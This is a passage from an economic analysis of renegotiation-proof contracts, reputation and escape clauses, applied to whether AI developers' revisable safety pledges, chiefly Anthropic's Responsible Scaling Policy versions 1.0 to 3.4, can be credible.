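Dewatripont also found that some commitment survives if the firm or its workers have private information. After entry, both sides might want to cut output, but the change may not be incentive compatible, meaning one side would gain by misrepresenting what it knows. The firm can then still be bound to produce more than it would like. Private information usually hurts people who want to share risk, but here it can help the parties by making their contract harder to rewrite.

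The entry game shows how this works if the incumbent learns its costs only after signing the contract, and neither the rival nor the workers can see them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that costs are low and the payoffs are the same as before. If costs are high, the incumbent earns 5 by accommodating but loses 12 in a price war. The contract now promises the workers 16 if the incumbent accommodates. A low-cost incumbent would fight, because fighting earns it 2 and accommodating would leave it with 5 − 16 = −11. A high-cost incumbent would accommodate and pay the workers, because losing 11 is better than losing 12 in a price war. The rival therefore expects 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 from entering, and stays out.

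If the rival did enter, a low-cost incumbent would pay the workers up to 3 for permission to accommodate. But a high-cost incumbent would also rather pay 3 than 16, so the workers cannot tell from the request which type they face. If they refuse, they have a 20 percent chance of collecting 16, which is worth 3.2 on average, so they turn down 3 and the contract survives. The size of the penalty now matters, because with a penalty of 4, refusing would be worth only 0.8 and the workers would accept an offer of 1.

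Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, analyse a similar game with slightly different payoffs. They find that no contract can make the incumbent fight both when its costs are low and when they are high. Under such a contract, the workers would receive the same amount from a low-cost firm as from a high-cost one, so they could safely accept any new offer that paid them more. A contract can survive renegotiation if it makes only the low-cost incumbent fight. In their game, such a contract deters entry when the probability of low costs is above two-thirds.

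Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude more generally that a renegotiation-proof contract has to let the party with the most to gain from an exception take it. A government that wants to commit itself to low inflation, for example, may have to leave room for periods of high unemployment, when inflation would help it most. An escape clause can therefore make a commitment more credible. In the entry game, however, the workers refuse to renegotiate because they might lose the 16 that the high-cost incumbent pays to use the exception. They would not have this reason to refuse if the exception were free to use.

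Their test of survival is fairly lenient, because a contract passes if the workers could hold some belief that would justify refusing the new offer. In the example, even the contract with a penalty of 4 would pass. But to turn down the offer of 3, the workers would have to believe that the probability of high costs was at least 75 percent, up from 20 percent initially. Receiving an offer might make them that suspicious, but the example doesn't require that it does.

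### What the other party cannot see

The other party may also be unable to see what the outsider did. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) studies this case with a bargaining game. In one version, a buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of either 1 or 3 for an item that is worthless to the seller. A seller with no contract would accept 1, so the buyer offers 1.

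Now suppose the seller has agreed to pay a backer 2 on any sale. The seller would lose 1 by accepting the low offer of 1 but gain 1 by accepting the high offer of 3, so a buyer who wants the item has to offer 3. If the buyer offers 1, the seller could ask the backer to take 0.5 instead of 2, and both would gain. But the backer cannot see the offer. A backer who suspects that the buyer offered 3 and the seller wants to keep more of it will refuse, and the seller then has to turn the low offer down. If the backer could see the offer, or check it later, the commitment would fail.

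The same ignorance does not always help. For example, two companies might choose between technical standards A and B, one after the other. Each wants to match the other, but the first to choose prefers A and the second prefers B. The second company wants to commit to B so that the first has to choose B too, and it signs a contract with a backer that penalises it for choosing A. If the first company chooses A anyway, the second can ask the backer for permission to match, offering slightly more than the backer would receive if the second company stuck to B. That amount is the same whatever the first company did, so the backer cannot lose by agreeing. The first company can therefore safely choose A.

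Gerratana and Koçkesen show that when contracts with third parties can be freely renegotiated, they allow only the outcomes that the players would have reached anyway by making the best choice available at each step. When the other party cannot see everything, many more outcomes are possible. In a larger version of the bargaining game, for example, any offer by the buyer can be part of an equilibrium. This shows what a contract could achieve, but does not predict that it will.

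### Whether the outsider can see the contract

The rival in the entry game stays out only if it believes that the contract exists. If the rival cannot see the contract, the incumbent has an incentive to claim to have one even if it does not. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that outsiders cannot observe can still work as commitments. He found that they cannot in a standard case where a known contract can solve the ordinary problems between employer and employee, and both have the same preferences over income and effort. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same with or without hidden contracts.

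Katz also found an exception that probably covers many real contracts. Terms that employers include to motivate employees or share risk with them can also commit an employee to behave in a certain way towards outsiders, even if nobody intended that. An outsider who knows why the employer needs these terms can expect the contract to contain them without having read it.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that Katz's result leaves more room for hidden contracts to affect the outcome when players move in turn. An equilibrium in Katz's sense can rest on a threat the player would not want to carry out, such as the incumbent's threat of a price war, and a hidden contract can give an agent a reason to carry it out. They also consider an outsider who can see that someone has paid to hire an agent but cannot see the contract. The outsider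 might infer that the contract is tough, because a soft one would not have been worth the cost. Their argument assumes that nobody renegotiates the contract once the game has started.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, allow for renegotiation and find that it still matters whether the rival can see the contract. If it can, the incumbent gets the best outcome possible under any contract that survives renegotiation. In their entry game, the rival then stays out when low costs are likely enough. If the rival cannot see the contract, it may stay out or enter, depending on what it expects.

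An outsider who has seen a contract may not know whether it is still in force. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study contracts that the parties announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. They find that an announcement can still influence an opponent in some settings, depending partly on whether tougher behaviour by one side encourages the other to be tougher too and on how each side's actions affect the other's welfare.

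### A developer's pledge and its audiences

These models are about firms, workers and lenders, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. But developers do aim to influence outsiders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped its policy would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar ones, in what it called "a race to the top", and would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements.

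Suppose a developer tries to reassure these outsiders by agreeing not to weaken its pledge without its investors' consent. The company would get 2 from holding back a model and 5 from releasing it, the same payoffs as fighting and accommodating in the entry game. The workers in that game had to receive something before they would free the incumbent from its contract, but the investors need no payment because they own a share of the extra 3. Anyone who expects the developer to want the change should expect the investors to approve it, so requiring their consent adds no credibility. The same is true of a board whose members would gain from the release or who see their job as protecting the company's value.

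Such a board may still catch mistakes or make managers explain themselves, and a slow approval process makes the pledge harder to change. But to judge whether the pledge will hold, an outsider needs to know what the board would lose by dropping it.

The entry game shows how large that loss has to be. If the penalty is replaced with a right for the workers to veto accommodation, the result depends on v, the value they place on the extra work a price war would bring. If the incumbent can pay them to waive the veto, it will offer up to 3, so the veto holds only if v is greater than 3. If they cannot accept payment, any v above zero is enough. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, credits Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) with the general point that contracts with third parties can survive renegotiation when one party cannot easily compensate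 the other. A body with a modest stake in a developer's safeguards could therefore be a strong counterparty if the developer cannot buy its consent.

A developer usually knows more than its board about how dangerous a model is or how close its rivals are. Private information gave protection in the entry game because the workers refused the new offer, which would have lost them 16 if the incumbent was misleading them. Directors who gain from a release lose much less by believing an exaggerated account of a rival's progress, so their ignorance does little to protect the pledge.

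The pledge's effect also depends on which outsiders it is meant to influence. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, other developers' frameworks followed Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks. Anthropic's policy therefore seems to have influenced rivals and governments even though the company could revise it. But this is weak evidence that they believed Anthropic would keep its promise. A rival can copy a framework because copying takes little effort or because governments ask for one, and a legislature can borrow its structure while doubting that the developer will stick to it.

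Legislators and employees can also respond after a revision, by passing a law or resigning. The rival in the entry game decides only once, as would a government that could regulate only once. A government that can legislate later loses mainly time if it relies on a pledge that fails, though the delay could be harmful when the technology is moving fast. Recruits may find it harder to reverse their decision if they moved countries or turned down other jobs.

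Critics of the industry seem to have given the pledge more weight than its wording justified. In a personal post, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". After the February 2026 revision, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people were concluding that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. A revisable pledge can influence outsiders for longer than the economic models predict, because the models assume that outsiders foresee any rewriting and discount the contract from the start, while real outsiders may take the pledge at face value until the first major revision.

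The analogy fits rivals least well. An incumbent wants its rival to expect aggression and back off, whereas a developer that pledges to pause wants its rivals to expect restraint and slow down too. They could use the pause to get ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing AI firms, starts from the worry that if one firm slows down, the other will press on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing developers and finds instead that when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others also slow down, but only part of the way. Gan adds that the response depends on how the market rewards the leader, and concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every developer. Even a pledge that everyone believed might therefore do little to restrain rivals.

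The entry contract also backs a threat, whereas a safety framework contains promises. If the threat works, the rival stays out and the incumbent never has to fight. But a developer has to keep its promises even when they have had their intended effect, so it may still be tempted to rewrite them.

If only the framework itself requires a board's approval, the board is in a weaker position than the workers in the entry game, because a developer that can amend the framework on its own can also remove that requirement.

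## Promises that the promisor can rewrite alone

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement, so the change is not renegotiation in the strict sense. Parties renegotiate only if each expects to gain, or at least not to lose. A developer that can revise a pledge alone has a reason to do so whenever it gains, however much others lose.

### What a right to refuse is worth

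Suppose a developer has promised a group of hospitals to hold back a model until it has finished a safeguard against cyberattacks. Keeping the promise costs the developer 5 and is worth 8 to the hospitals. If the hospitals can refuse a change, the developer would have to pay them at least 8 to agree to one. It would pay at most 5, so the promise holds. If the developer can revise the promise alone, it will drop the promise. The developer then gains 5 and the hospitals lose 8, a net loss of 3.

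Now suppose the hospitals have improved their own defences, so that the promise is worth only 3 to them. They would accept any price above 3 to release the developer, and the developer would pay anything below 5, so both sides gain at a price of 4. A developer that can revise the promise alone would also drop it, but would pay the hospitals nothing.

| Cost to the developer | Value to the hospitals | If the hospitals can refuse | If the developer can revise alone |
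|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Developer keeps the promise | Developer drops it, for a net loss of 3 |
| 5 | 3 | Developer pays between 3 and 5 to drop it, for a net gain of 2 | Developer drops it for nothing, for a net gain of 2 |

Renegotiation ends a promise only when keeping it burdens the developer more than it benefits the other party, whereas unilateral revision also ends promises whose benefit exceeds the burden. But this comparison covers only the two parties. The hospitals, for example, might sell their consent to a release that leaves banks exposed.

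The hospitals could save the promise by paying the developer between 5 and 8 to keep it. But they would be paying for something they already had, and a developer that expected such payments could threaten to revise its promises to collect them. The public that benefits from a safety framework is also too large and scattered to raise the money. If every member of the public had a veto over revisions instead, a single person could hold the developer to a useless promise.

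The developer can also lose from being free to revise its promise. Suppose the hospitals would have given it 6 in advance for a promise they believed, perhaps by signing up early as customers. The developer would have gained 1 and the hospitals 2. If the hospitals expect the developer to revise the promise, they give nothing, and both sides miss the gain. The developer should therefore want the hospitals to have a right to refuse revisions, at least when it makes the promise.

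A developer's pledge also lacks some of the protections that help ordinary contracts survive. The wage contract and the entry contract lasted because one side did not know enough to make or accept a new offer. A developer can revise its own pledge without making an offer, so what outsiders know or suspect does not matter until after the change.

Safety pledges have one advantage over many of the contracts that economists study, because the public still has a reason to want them kept when they fall due. Unlike the teacher's test, which was no use to anybody once the pupils had studied, a safeguard does most of its good after the model is released. A counterparty that represented the public would therefore often refuse to waive the promise. These pledges are weak mainly because nobody can refuse a change, and less because everybody will want one. The difference from other contracts is one of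 degree, since the public also gains from better models, and a government that wanted to use the model itself might readily agree to its release.

### Plans that later managers would rewrite

When a plan has no counterparty, its maker is the person most likely to disrupt it later. Economists often treat this as a game between successive decision-makers, such as a company's management this year and its management next year. Each controls only its own choices but also cares about later ones.

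A plan is revision-proof if its maker will at no later point want to replace it, given what the change would cost. Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a precise version for the case where changes cost nothing, which he called reconsideration-proofness, in 1996. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, restates his definitions. A strategy here is a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible history, including histories in which someone has departed from the plan. It is weakly reconsideration-proof if it meets two conditions:

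- It is subgame-perfect, so that no decision-maker, after any history, gains by departing from it when the successors will follow it.
- It gives the decision-maker the same value after every history. If V(h) is the value of carrying on with the strategy after history h, then V(h) must equal some constant V̄ for every h.

It is strongly reconsideration-proof if no other weakly reconsideration-proof strategy has a higher V̄.

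The strategy must give the decision-maker equal value after every history. If it gave less after one history than after another, the decision-maker would ignore what had happened and switch to the better continuation, because no one else is there to object. The requirement therefore rules out threats that work by making things worse after bad behaviour, as most do.

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each year's decision-maker chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x − x′, where x′ is the successor's choice. Each also values later years' payoffs at a discount. We can think of x as how far each year's management relaxes a safety rule. Each management benefits from relaxing the rule but suffers if the next year's management relaxes it too.

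The first management would most like to relax the rule completely and have nobody relax it again. It would get 1, and every later management would get 0. A threat could support this plan. If any later management relaxes the rule, all its successors relax it completely. That management would gain at most 1 from its own choice and lose 1 from its successor's, so no single management can gain by departing from the plan. But the second management, which gets 0, would rather announce the same plan again with itself in first place.

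For every management to earn the same positive amount, say 0.1 a year, each would have to relax the rule by 0.1 less than the one before, which would become impossible within eleven years. The highest amount they can all earn is therefore the same 0, and Nozawa shows that they can achieve it if each copies the one before. If the rule stands at 0.3 and one management relaxes it to 0.8, the next also chooses 0.8, and the first earns nothing from the change.

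A developer that loosens its framework and says it will stick to the new version is in a similar position to the first management, because its future leaders will be able to say the same about their own versions.

Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, extended Kocherlakota's idea to choices whose effects build up over time, such as saving. In their equilibrium, no decision-maker would rather have been an earlier one, which rules out plans that later decision-makers would restart. The first decision-maker also cannot gain by doing as it likes and leaving its successor to start the plan.

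Bassetto and colleagues consider a household that gives too much weight to the present. Suppose output is the square root of capital, and the household discounts each future year by 10 percent and gives everything after the current year only half weight. If each year's self does what suits it, the household saves 29 percent of output. If it could bind its later selves, it would have them save 45 percent. Under the conditions that Bassetto and colleagues set, saving starts at no more than about 35 percent and rises gradually towards 43 percent. If it started at 43 percent, the first self would do better by saving little and letting the next self begin the plan. Bassetto and colleagues use this slow rise to explain why institutions have to build goodwill gradually. It also suggests that people should not fully trust a new promise of good behaviour right away.

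A decision-maker who restarts a plan is doing much the same thing as two parties who renegotiate a contract. *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (Asheim, 1997) treats both with one general concept. *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* (Frug and Gavan, 2025) describes a version in which every equilibrium is in either a "good" or a "bad" set. A good equilibrium leads only to good continuations, and never to a point where the players would all prefer to switch to another good one. A bad equilibrium leads, with some probability, to a point where they would switch to a good one. Players therefore do not abandon a plan for an attractive alternative if they can see that they would soon abandon it too.

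Frug and Gavan illustrate this with an adviser who reports on a quantity between 0 and 1 and always wants the listener's estimate to be 0.125 too high. The adviser first learns whether the quantity is above 0.4, and later learns its exact value. The adviser and the listener would both like the adviser to report the first finding honestly and then stay silent. But after a report of "above 0.4", both would also like a second report on whether the quantity is above 0.45, so they would drop the plan for the adviser to stay silent.

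This gives the adviser a reason to lie at the start. An adviser who knows that the quantity is below 0.4 expects it to be 0.2 on average and wants an estimate of 0.325. Telling the truth produces an estimate of 0.2, while saying "above 0.4" and then "below 0.45" produces 0.425, which is closer to what the adviser wants. In the only revision-proof equilibrium, the adviser says nothing useful until learning the exact value, and then reports only whether it is above 0.25. The report is less informative because neither side can rule out a later change that both would welcome.

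Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, study a dynasty, a line of players who each inherit the game from the last. They call a strategy revision-proof if it withstands joint deviations by several members of the line as well as deviations by one. A path is not revision-proof if the players can sustain it only by threatening to move to something worse than an available alternative. However, Ales and Sleet find that for an important class of games, careful choice of what would follow a deviation can make many paths revision-proof, and in some cases all of them, so a plan can sometimes hold even when the players are free to rewrite it.

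Frug and Gavan construct a game with no final period in which nobody can consistently divide the equilibria into good and bad, although this is possible in every version of the game that ends. A developer's framework has no fixed end date either, so we may not always be able to say whether it is revision-proof.

### Reputation in place of a counterparty

The models of later decision-makers generally assume that changing the plan carries no penalty. But a developer that weakens a public pledge may lose goodwill, as customers buy elsewhere, staff leave or governments become less friendly. This loss can partly substitute for a counterparty, because it penalizes the developer for a change that nobody can forbid.

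Let g be the one-time gain from revising the pledge, r the goodwill the developer loses in each later period, and δ the discount factor, which is how much the developer values something next period compared with the same thing now. If the goodwill never returns, its total value is

δr + δ²r + δ³r + … = δr ÷ (1 − δ).

Revising therefore pays unless

g ≤ δr ÷ (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and r = 2, the limit is (0.9 × 2) ÷ 0.1 = 18, so the developer keeps its pledge when the gain from revising it, g, is 10 but revises it when g is 30. For a pause commitment, g is likely to grow as models become more capable, because the developer is holding back a more valuable product. A developer's record of keeping its pledge when g was 10 is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when g is 30. For the pledge to hold at 30, the developer would have to lose about 3.3 in goodwill each period after revising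 it, instead of 2.

The limit also depends heavily on δ. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit drops from 18 to 8, and the pledge no longer holds even at 10. A developer might discount the future this much if it is short of money, or if it thinks the next release will decide which companies survive. A company that expects to be either bankrupt or dominant in ten years has little reason to care about its goodwill then.

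If everyone can foresee that a developer will eventually revise its pledge, the developer may revise it early. Suppose revising would earn the developer 10 this year, and everyone knows that it would earn 30 in five years. The developer will give up its goodwill then in any case, so keeping the pledge now protects only five years of goodwill, worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59), or about 7.4. That is less than 10, so the developer revises now.

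Goodwill can still support a smaller promise. If the gain from breaking a pledge is proportional to the delay it requires, and a one-year delay gives g = 30, then a six-month delay gives g = 15 and the promise holds. *Credible Forward Guidance*, a study of central banks that promise to keep interest rates low after a crisis, reaches a similar conclusion. The central bank can credibly keep rates low for longer than it would with no promise, but not for as long as it would if it could commit fully. How much the bank loses by falling short depends on how long its reputation suffers if it goes back on its word.

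Outsiders rarely know g or r well enough to say whether a pledge will hold, so they may do better to treat commitment as a matter of degree. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, use the term "quasi commitment" for a policymaker who makes the best plan available but is tempted into abandoning it with a constant probability. If that probability is 10 percent a year, the plan lasts ten years on average. Full commitment and complete discretion are the two extremes. However, assuming a constant probability probably makes a pause commitment look more reliable than it is, since the developer is more likely to abandon it when the stakes are high.

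### When outsiders would rather forgive

The limit of 18 assumes that outsiders never forgive the developer, though they may have good reasons to. Customers who stop using the best model lose something useful, employees who resign lose good jobs, and a government that excludes a developer from public contracts has to use something worse. If each period of punishment leaves the developer worse off by 2 and outsiders worse off by 1, both sides gain by ending it.

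Suppose the developer and outsiders reconcile after one period. The developer then loses only δr = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, a tenth of the original penalty, and the pledge that held at g = 10 now fails whenever g exceeds 1.8. If outsiders keep up the punishment for T periods, the penalty is 18 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ), so protecting the pledge at g = 10 takes eight periods. The developer made the original revision alone, but ending the punishment early is an agreement between the two sides, and therefore a renegotiation.

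*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) gives a small example of the problem. Two players play the same game twice. In the first round they would like to earn 4 each, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second round they can settle on an outcome worth 3 each or one worth 1 each. The threat of the worse outcome would deter cheating, since a player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 later. But if someone cheats, both players still prefer 3 to 1 in the second round, so they forgive. Because both players expect this, they cannot sustain the 4 in the first round.

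In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked which punishments would survive if players could talk things over after every round. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation of it is worse for both players than another of its continuations. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently reached the same definition, which they called internal consistency.

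Farrell and Maskin's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 3 and the other loses 1. A threat of permanent mutual cheating is not renegotiation-proof, because after one of them cheats, both players would rather go back to earning 2 than stay at 0.

A different punishment is renegotiation-proof. For one round, the offender cooperates while the victim cheats, so the offender loses 1 and the victim earns 3. After that they both cooperate again. The victim has no reason to forgive early, because it earns 3 from the punishment and would earn only 2 from cooperation. The offender gained 1 by cheating, but in the next round it ends up 3 worse off than if both had cooperated. With δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 at the time of the offence, which is more than the gain. The offender accepts the punishment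 because refusing it would only postpone the return to cooperation.

Farrell and Maskin's general result is that patient players can sustain payoffs of v₁ and v₂ if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions aⁱ with which to punish that player such that

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

Here cᵢ(aⁱ) is the most the offender could get during the punishment, even by resisting it, and gⱼ(aⁱ) is what the other player gets. The punishment has to leave the offender worse off than usual and the punisher at least as well off as usual. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions (*A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, 2018).

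How much cooperation survives depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players lose nothing from the possibility of forgiveness. Two firms that fix prices do lose something, because a firm under punishment can always slightly undercut its punisher, so it is hard to hurt one without hurting the other. For one such market, Farrell and Maskin calculate that full collusion is possible only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of the profits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they make the same choice, no useful punishment survives.

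The same test suggests which critics a developer should take seriously. Customers who can switch to an equally good rival and engineers with equally good offers elsewhere lose nothing by leaving for good, and a government that fines the developer gains revenue. Hospitals that rely on the developer's model and employees with valuable unsold shares would hurt themselves by punishing it. Suppose a quarter of the lost goodwill, 0.5 a period, comes from people who lose nothing by leaving and never return, and the other 1.5 from people who forgive after one period. The penalty is then (0.5 × 9) + (1.5 × 0.9) = 5.85, so the pledge holds at g = 5 but fails at g = 10.

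Punishments that cost the punisher nothing can run out as the stakes rise. Ray describes a lender who deters default partly by threatening to finance a worse project next time, which costs the lender nothing because both projects earn it the same interest. Suppose a borrower who defaults always suffers a penalty of 11, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The lender can safely lend 10, since the borrower owes 11. If the worse project would also cost the borrower 2.2 in the following period, the lender can safely lend 12. The more periods remain, the larger the loans can be. But the worse project can absorb only a limited amount of money. Once the loans are too large for it, the lender would have to lend less to carry out the threat, and would rather forgive. The threat is then no longer credible, so in a longer game lending falls back to 10 before it can grow again. Likewise, customers may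 be able to punish a developer at little loss to themselves while its rivals are close behind, but not once its models are far ahead.

A punisher who is indifferent between punishing and forgiving is also easy to buy off. In Ray's analysis the lender has no reason to forgive, but it would have one if the borrower could offer a small fee. A developer might similarly offer critical customers a discount or give a disappointed employee a raise.

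Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only the continuations of one plan, but players might also switch to a different plan that they both prefer. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players at any point. They found that some games have no such equilibrium, and that the test may be too strict because it can reject a plan in favour of one that would not last. Bernheim and Ray proposed a less demanding standard, which some equilibria always meet. They allow players to resist a tempting alternative if that alternative is open to the same objection.

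Other economists have worried less about forgiveness. In work by DeMarzo (1988), as Farrell and Maskin describe it, the original plan is a social norm, and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. For a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. A professional norm among safety researchers might work like this if a few of them could revive an old complaint whenever others wanted to drop it.

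Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were right for more than two players, because some players could make deals without the rest. This matters for a developer with thousands of customers, because each customer who keeps up a boycott goes without the product but adds almost nothing to the pressure. The boycott could therefore collapse even if customers as a group would prefer to continue it. Theories in which a punishment ends only by joint agreement may overstate how long public anger lasts.

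### Exceptions and amendments

Making a promise harder to revise has a drawback, because circumstances change. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, Halac and Yared (2014) study the trade-off between commitment and flexibility for a government that is biased towards spending now and has to decide how much discretion to leave itself. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off between making a promise that people believe and keeping the freedom to change it.

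An escape clause can give a developer some of the benefits of both a binding promise and the freedom to revise it. Suppose a promise is worth 8 to its beneficiary. Keeping it usually costs the developer 5, but in one case in ten an unexpected problem raises the cost to 20. Keeping the promise is usually worth more than it costs, but not when the problem arises.

| Arrangement | Cost is 5 (nine cases in ten) | Cost is 20 (one case in ten) | Average joint gain |
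|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Kept, gain of 3 | Kept, loss of 12 | 1.5 |
| Free right to amend | Dropped, 0 | Dropped, 0 | 0 |
| Exception for which the developer pays the beneficiary 8 | Kept, gain of 3 | Dropped, 0 | 2.7 |

The developer pays 8 to avoid a cost of 20 but not to avoid a cost of 5. Any charge between 5 and 20 would sort these two cases correctly. A charge of exactly 8 also works for other costs, because the developer then uses the exception only when keeping the promise would cost it more than the 8 that the promise is worth to the beneficiary.

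The charge does not have to go to anyone. If it takes the form of wasted effort or embarrassment, the average gain falls to 1.9, still more than the 1.5 from a promise with no exceptions. The best charge would then be a little over 5, the smallest that still deters the developer in ordinary cases.

Central banking has a version of this arrangement. A government tempted to let inflation rise can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keep the power to dismiss the banker. Dismissal would do the government some harm, which protects the banker in normal times. After an extreme shock, the government would accept that harm rather than a rigid policy, so the banker gives way. The public can therefore expect low inflation most of the time and a flexible response in a crisis.

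An escape clause can also depend on a trigger, an event that has to happen before the developer may use the clause. If outsiders can verify the trigger, and it occurs only when the promise is not worth keeping, the developer can be allowed to use the clause without penalty. If only the developer can tell whether the trigger has occurred, a clause without a penalty is no better than a right to amend the promise without penalty, because the developer can always claim that the trigger has occurred.

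Many triggers fall in between. A rival's release of a powerful model, for example, is easy to verify but does not always make a safeguard too expensive. Suppose the trigger occurs whenever the safeguard costs 20, but also in a third of ordinary cases. A developer with a free exception would use it every time the trigger occurred, and the average gain would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. A charge of a little over 5 would stop it from using the exception in ordinary cases. Combining a verifiable trigger with a charge for use therefore works better than either alone, since the trigger limits when the developer can ask for an exception and the charge discourages it from asking without need.

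A general right to amend has neither of these limits, and its effects tend to last longer. After a developer uses an escape clause, the promise is still in the text and applies again once the emergency is over, whereas a deleted promise returns only if the developer decides to restore it, which it may have little reason to do.

Exceptions and amendments also affect reputation differently. When a developer invokes a verifiable exception, outsiders can check whether it met the conditions and punish it only if it did not. They often cannot check an amendment this way, so they risk discouraging useful corrections if they punish every amendment and leaving the pledge unprotected if they punish none.

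Even a well-designed escape clause works only if the developer cannot easily avoid it. Suppose using the clause lowers the developer's payoff by 8, but amending the framework lowers it by only 1.8 in lost goodwill because outsiders soon forgive. The developer will amend the framework and never use the clause. A notice period would help. If amendments took effect only after a year, the developer would have to keep its promise in the meantime or use the clause and accept the loss of 8. But the developer must not be able to shorten the notice period by amendment, so someone else must be able to enforce it.

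## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy contained a pause commitment, an escape clause and a right to amend. If pausing became too burdensome, Anthropic could therefore invoke the escape clause or amend the policy, and it chose to amend.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the changes, with brief reasons for most of them.

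| Version | In force from | Main changes | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, required safeguards and a pause commitment | A way to prepare for risks that did not exist yet |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception for rivals' conduct | Rushed tests were worse, and the policy needed more flexibility |
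| 2.1 | 31 March 2025, five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one | Clearer rules on which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 | A security standard that covers fewer insiders | "A minor revision" |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 | No general pause commitment; industry recommendations, roadmaps and risk reports | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and safeguards too hard for one company |
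| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for faster AI research; an explicit freedom to pause | Readers had pointed out unclear wording |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More oversight of risk reports by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None beyond a description of the change |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | A closer match to the danger of concern |

The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists changes to two of the thresholds, the dates each report covers, redactions, and how the company governs and reviews the reports.

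### The promise to pause and its exceptions

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous their abilities were, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If the company's models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards were adequate.

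Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would require. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but omitted that promise from version 2.0. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 that it had recognised early on that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

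A developer that pauses while a reckless rival continues may not make the world safer. In its September 2023 template, METR suggested an escape clause for this situation, and Anthropic wrote its own versions.

| Text | When the developer may carry on | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is not safe |
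| Version 1.0 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Another developer has crossed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |

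In 2024, Anthropic made it much easier to invoke the exception that let it release a model without a required safeguard. Version 1.0 of the policy required an emergency on the scale of a war, whereas version 2.0 required only a careless competitor. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to the danger in that case. For example, if a rival's unprotected model already gave a terrorist group a 10 percent chance of success, and releasing Anthropic's model without the safeguard raised this to 11 percent, Anthropic would have added only one percentage point.

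However, the rival can reason the same way about Anthropic. If each company expects the other to release an unprotected model soon, each can conclude that its own release will make little difference, and neither builds the safeguard. METR's version makes this a little less likely, because few chief executives would want to tell the authorities that their own company's work is unsafe. Anthropic's version also included a deterrent, since the company would have to make a public admission, but Anthropic itself would decide whether a rival had met the condition.

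### Corrections that moved the rule

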